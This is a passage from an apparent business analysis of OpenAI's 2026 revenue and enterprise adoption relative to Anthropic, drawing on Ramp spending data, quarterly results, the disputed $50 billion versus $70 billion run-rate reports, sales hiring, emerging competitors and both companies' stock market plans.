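On 27 April, five weeks after the FT's hiring report, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026. The shortfalls came after Anthropic gained ground in coding and in sales to businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Only three full months of the year had passed, so OpenAI must have missed at least some of these targets before or around the time of the hiring report.

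This is better evidence of trouble than Ramp's index, because it comes from OpenAI's own accounts and covers customers of every size. But Anthropic probably did not cause all of the trouble. ChatGPT had also failed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and too many subscribers were cancelling. Anthropic had little to do with either problem if the users were leaving for Gemini or had lost interest.

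### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data

In May, Ramp reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in adoption among its clients in April, by 34.4 to 32.3 per cent. Ramp's economist, Kharazian, warned in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that this did not make Anthropic the definitive leader. Ramp changed its method in June, which reversed the April result.

| Month in 2026 | Ramp's method | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic | Anthropic's lead (points) |
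|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Original | 32.3% | 34.4% | 2.1 |
| April | Revised | 39.6% | 38.5% | −1.1 |
| May | Revised | 39.5% | 41.0% | 1.5 |
| June | Revised | 39.5% | 42.4% | 2.9 |
| October | Revised | 40.6% | 44.8% | 4.2 |

The revised April rates are calculated from the monthly changes that Ramp published with its May figures. On these figures, OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April, and Anthropic passed it in May. The June rates come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and the October rates come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

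Under the revised method, OpenAI's rate rose one point from April to October, while Anthropic's rose 6.3. OpenAI's October rate is 8.3 points above its original April rate, but the change of method accounts for 7.3 of those points. The remaining one-point gain is uncertain because Ramp's sample grew from about 50,000 businesses early in the year to more than 85,000, and the new clients may differ from the old ones. The FRED Blog describes OpenAI's rate as having levelled off since late 2025.

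Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 2.5 points in May to 0.34 in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. By then, most businesses in the sample that were likely to try Claude may already have done so.

### The summer recovery

OpenAI's revenue rose sharply over the summer even though its adoption rate hardly moved. By mid-August its annualised revenue was above $40 billion, about twice the level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). In *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quoted by Willison, the FT put the increase since the end of June at 35 per cent and linked it to the July launch of the GPT-5.6 models, after "a sluggish start to the year".

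Businesses contributed a large part of the increase. OpenAI's enterprise business reportedly grew by 32 per cent in July. Three months of growth at that rate would multiply sales by 2.3, which fits OpenAI's later statement that its annualised enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter.

Ramp's clients showed the same pattern. Kharazian found in August that their spending was growing faster on OpenAI than on Anthropic so far that quarter, although more of them paid Anthropic. OpenAI was therefore growing mainly by selling more to existing customers. Ramp would not disclose the amounts, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian site that carried a version of a TechCrunch article on the finding.

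The companies' quarterly revenue gives the firmest comparison.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |

*OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives those for the third. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue is calculated from its stock market filing, which shows growth of 144 per cent in the second quarter. Wheatley gives that growth as "more than 50%". Growth close to 50 per cent would mean Anthropic was already ahead in the first quarter, but Dina reports that it first passed OpenAI in the second.

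In the third quarter OpenAI's revenue grew by 49 per cent and Anthropic's by about 47 per cent. OpenAI was no longer growing more slowly than Anthropic, but Anthropic's lead in revenue widened from $4.9 billion to $7.0 billion. Part of that lead comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

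A change in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also makes OpenAI's spring results look worse. Until about April, OpenAI received revenue when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to Azure cloud customers. Losing that income would have reduced second-quarter growth even if no customer had left. The amount is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the weak quarter it explains.

More than half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reportedly came from businesses, a share the company had expected to reach only by the end of the year. That would put its business revenue for the quarter at somewhat over $5 billion. If Anthropic still earned about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses, its business revenue was about $13.6 billion.

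OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell as a share of revenue from 150 to 109 per cent. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives a third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion, which may include costs that the adjusted figure leaves out. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was $567 million.

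Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) also reports a gain for OpenAI, estimating that its share of business spending through the API rose from 27 to 31 per cent in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40 to 55 per cent and Google's fell from 21 to 9. As an investor in Anthropic, Menlo has a reason to exaggerate Anthropic's share but not OpenAI's. Even so, a four-point gain is small for an estimate of this kind. On these figures, Anthropic gained share from Google and smaller suppliers, with no net loss for OpenAI.

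### Whether annualised revenue was $50 billion or $70 billion

In late November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. The figure of about $70 billion also reported then was a forecast for the end of December.

The $70 billion figure first appeared on 29 September, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualised revenue was "almost" at that level and had grown by more than 70 per cent since the start of July. Nine days later, the FT reported that annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, used the competing reports to trace the discrepancy. According to The Information, an unnamed investor produced the higher estimate after Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that annualised revenue had grown by 70 per cent over the quarter. The FT attributed the estimate to investors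 who were trying to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's.

Reports still conflict on whether the earlier figure came from OpenAI. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated $70 billion to investors at a separate event, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributes the figure to the company. However, a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.

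The investor may have reached "almost" $70 billion by applying the 70 per cent growth to the wrong starting figure. If annualised revenue had risen by 35 per cent to $40 billion by mid-August, it was about $30 billion at the end of June, and growth of 70 per cent from there gives $51 billion. Adding 70 per cent to the August figure instead gives $68 billion, but this counts the growth of July and early August twice. No source confirms that the investor did this, and an attempt to count partner sales as Anthropic does could also have raised the estimate.

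The quarterly results strongly support the lower figure. OpenAI reported revenue of $10 billion for the quarter. Annualised revenue rising steadily from $30 billion to $50 billion would produce that amount, since it averages $40 billion a year. A rise from $41 billion to $70 billion would have produced nearly $14 billion.

On 9 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its revenue to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, mostly through growth in its enterprise business. In a comparison published in *AI* on 26 November, Parekh (2026) listed revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. An animation at the top shows both figures as current, but Parekh writes in the text that OpenAI's revenue is "headed to" that level. The OpenAI figure probably comes from the forecast Bloomberg reported.

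OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The shortfall fits the October forecast, because steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have reached about $62.5 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20 per cent less than that. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would have needed to grow by 40 per cent in December alone.

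Quarterly revenue can rise while annualised revenue stays flat. If OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, the company would take in $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. The annualised figure is also partly a projection. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds its income from current subscriptions to an estimate of a year's income from usage, based on recent usage. A few busy or quiet weeks could therefore change the figure considerably.

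### Why a few large accounts matter so much

OpenAI could double its business revenue while its adoption rate stayed almost constant because a few customers do most of the spending. Kharazian reported in November that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue.

In a hypothetical market, 10,000 businesses together spend $100 million a year with OpenAI and Anthropic. The top 100 spend $80 million, or $800,000 each, and the other 9,900 spend $20 million, or about $2,000 each. If OpenAI loses 100 of the smaller customers, its adoption rate falls by one percentage point and its annual revenue falls by about $200,000. If one large customer moves a quarter of its spending to Claude, OpenAI loses the same amount of revenue, but its adoption rate doesn't change.

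This is a much better objection to judging the contest by adoption rates than the OpenAI spokesman's point about credit cards. It also gives OpenAI a good reason to employ people to manage large accounts, because an account director who keeps one large customer does more for revenue than an advertisement that brings in 300 small ones.

Unlike the imaginary insurer, most of the biggest AI spenders in Ramp's data are technology, finance and technical services companies with venture capital funding. The median business in the top 1 per cent spends $10,200 per employee each month, or about $12 million a year for a company of 100 people. At the overall median rate, a company that size would spend less than $20,000 a year. A company in the top 1 per cent probably has engineers who can compare models, so it has less need of a technical ambassador. It may want better prices and more capacity from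 OpenAI.

In October, spending on tokens grew by 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic. Anthropic's token revenue was roughly twice OpenAI's, based on the token shares and average prices in an undated edition of Ramp's dashboard, so OpenAI's growth would have added about twice as many dollars as Anthropic's. Both increases were small, and one month is too short to establish a trend. Growth of 2 per cent a month is also consistent with the flat revenue the Wall Street Journal described.

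### How much of the recovery came from hiring

Dina reports that Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's third-quarter recovery to its new models, steep price cuts and greater emphasis on AI agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* similarly mentions demand for newer models and enterprise products. Neither explanation includes a larger sales force, though selling agents to big companies requires staff.

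OpenAI's new models may explain the growth, since revenue jumped within weeks of GPT-5.6's launch in July. Kharazian wrote on X that developers were increasingly choosing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models, while Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 had been a disappointment. Fable's customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. TechCrunch wrote that this comparison might be too simple, because Anthropic built Fable for a narrower range of work.

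Businesses could respond quickly because many already had accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In May, Ramp found that 52 per cent of the businesses paying either company paid both. These businesses can send more work to OpenAI the day it releases a better model, without signing a contract or meeting a salesperson.

Mills also reported that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Mills's sources were wrong about the total, so they may be wrong about this too. If the claim is right, it favours the new models as an explanation, since business salespeople do not sell ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals.

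The effect of prices is less clear. Codex was already cheaper than Claude Code, and in the spring OpenAI was giving some of it away. Ramp doesn't count free use, so these offers could have won over developers months before those developers appeared in its figures. On Ramp's undated dashboard, the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 42 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for Anthropic's. Average prices also fall when customers choose cheaper models, so price cuts don't account for all of the drop. At the lower average price, customers have to buy about 1.7 times as many tokens for OpenAI to earn as much as before. Yet OpenAI's share of the tokens fell by three percentage points over the same period.

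OpenAI also got some help from Anthropic's shortage of computing power, which led to frequent outages in the spring and limits on usage. Dario Amodei said Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. Businesses kept signing up with Anthropic, but the shortage may have pushed some of their work to Codex. Anthropic then arranged to use more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity at a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, which should have reduced OpenAI's advantage.

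The market was also growing so fast that OpenAI would have grown quickly just by keeping its share. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, an average of about 50 per cent a quarter.

New sales staff take much longer to affect revenue. Suppose a salesperson joins on 1 May, spends two months learning the products and then takes six months to win a large contract. The customer would sign in January 2027, and metered charges would build up only after engineers had connected the system. These periods are assumptions, but even if both were half as long, the customer wouldn't sign until September. Few people hired after the FT's report could therefore have contributed much to a jump in revenue in July.

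The technical consultants OpenAI was recruiting at the start of the year are more likely to have helped. By July some of them had been there for several months, and they could work with existing customers instead of finding new ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a consultant who already knew a bank's systems could help the bank switch to the model and find more uses for it. The launch and the consultants may therefore have made each other more valuable, so their effects are hard to separate.

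The autumn is a more direct test of the hiring, because OpenAI was still recruiting and people who had joined in the spring had had time to learn their jobs. Revenue nevertheless stopped growing. According to Landymore, insiders attributed this to customers who had not increased their spending. Account directors and deployment managers are hired to persuade customers to use more.

The Wall Street Journal's sources at least partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI released that model in November, so it can explain at most the second of the two flat months. Parekh notes that OpenAI's best public model tied with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index of model capability and had the same list price. But an early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

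None of this proves that the new employees failed. Revenue might have fallen without them, and a flat total could result from growing business sales and shrinking consumer sales. OpenAI has not published a breakdown for October and November. It also has not published a comparison of similar customers with and without an OpenAI engineer on site, which would be the most useful evidence.

AI spending by customer service and support departments is one sign of demand for the work these employees do. It made up 13.3 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 per cent in June. An AI customer service agent needs access to accounts, orders and company rules, so installing one is more like the insurer's project than like giving a programmer Codex. But engineering still accounted for 72 per cent. Kharazian also expects customer service to rely on cheaper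 models, so OpenAI might do more installation work there for less revenue.

### SpaceXAI as a third competitor

By October the fastest-growing supplier in Ramp's index was SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX and maker of the Grok models. Of Ramp's clients, 6.3 per cent were its customers. It gained 2.2 points that month, twice as much as Anthropic, while OpenAI gained nothing. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which used the older name xAI, put its July rate at 4 per cent.

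Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI could become "the next Anthropic". It has a strong coding product, a popular consumer agent and a lot of computing power. The comparison is reasonable, since Anthropic had about 4 per cent of Ramp's clients early in 2025 and six times as many a year later. But xAI accounted for 1.5 per cent of tokens on Ramp's undated dashboard, which suggests many of its customers were only trying it out. SpaceX also benefits from Anthropic's growth because it rents computing capacity to the company.

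Other suppliers were also becoming more competitive. Forlini reported that Google's new Neon model was taking market share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Amazon, which had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, released its own open model in December. Some businesses were using platforms that offer cheap open-source and Chinese models, though 96 per cent of those businesses also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

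More competition makes OpenAI's expansion riskier. The average price of a million tokens fell by 21 per cent in one month that autumn, and Kharazian expects new entrants to push prices down faster. A deployment engineer costs OpenAI the same whatever tokens sell for. If prices halve, each customer the engineer looks after must use twice as many tokens to bring in the same revenue.

### The stock market plans

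Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In September, Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026.

These plans would have given OpenAI a reason to increase its business sales even if Anthropic had not been taking its customers. To sell shares at a high price, OpenAI had to show that its revenue from businesses was growing. Axios described business adoption as a key measure for investors, because business customers usually bring in more revenue than consumers.

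But the listing does not rule out Anthropic as part of the explanation. Once Anthropic published its accounts, investors could compare the two companies directly, and the confusion over $70 billion may have begun with an attempt to do that. In early December, OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and its target valuation. Forlini suggests slowing growth could be one reason.

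OpenAI had $130 billion, according to Forlini's source, and expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026. At that rate its money would last almost three years, so it could wait for its new sales staff to become productive. People hired in the spring and summer of 2026 would be winning their first large contracts around the start of 2027, shortly before the planned listing. That timing may be a coincidence, because in March some investors still expected OpenAI to go public in 2026, before most of the new staff could have made a difference.
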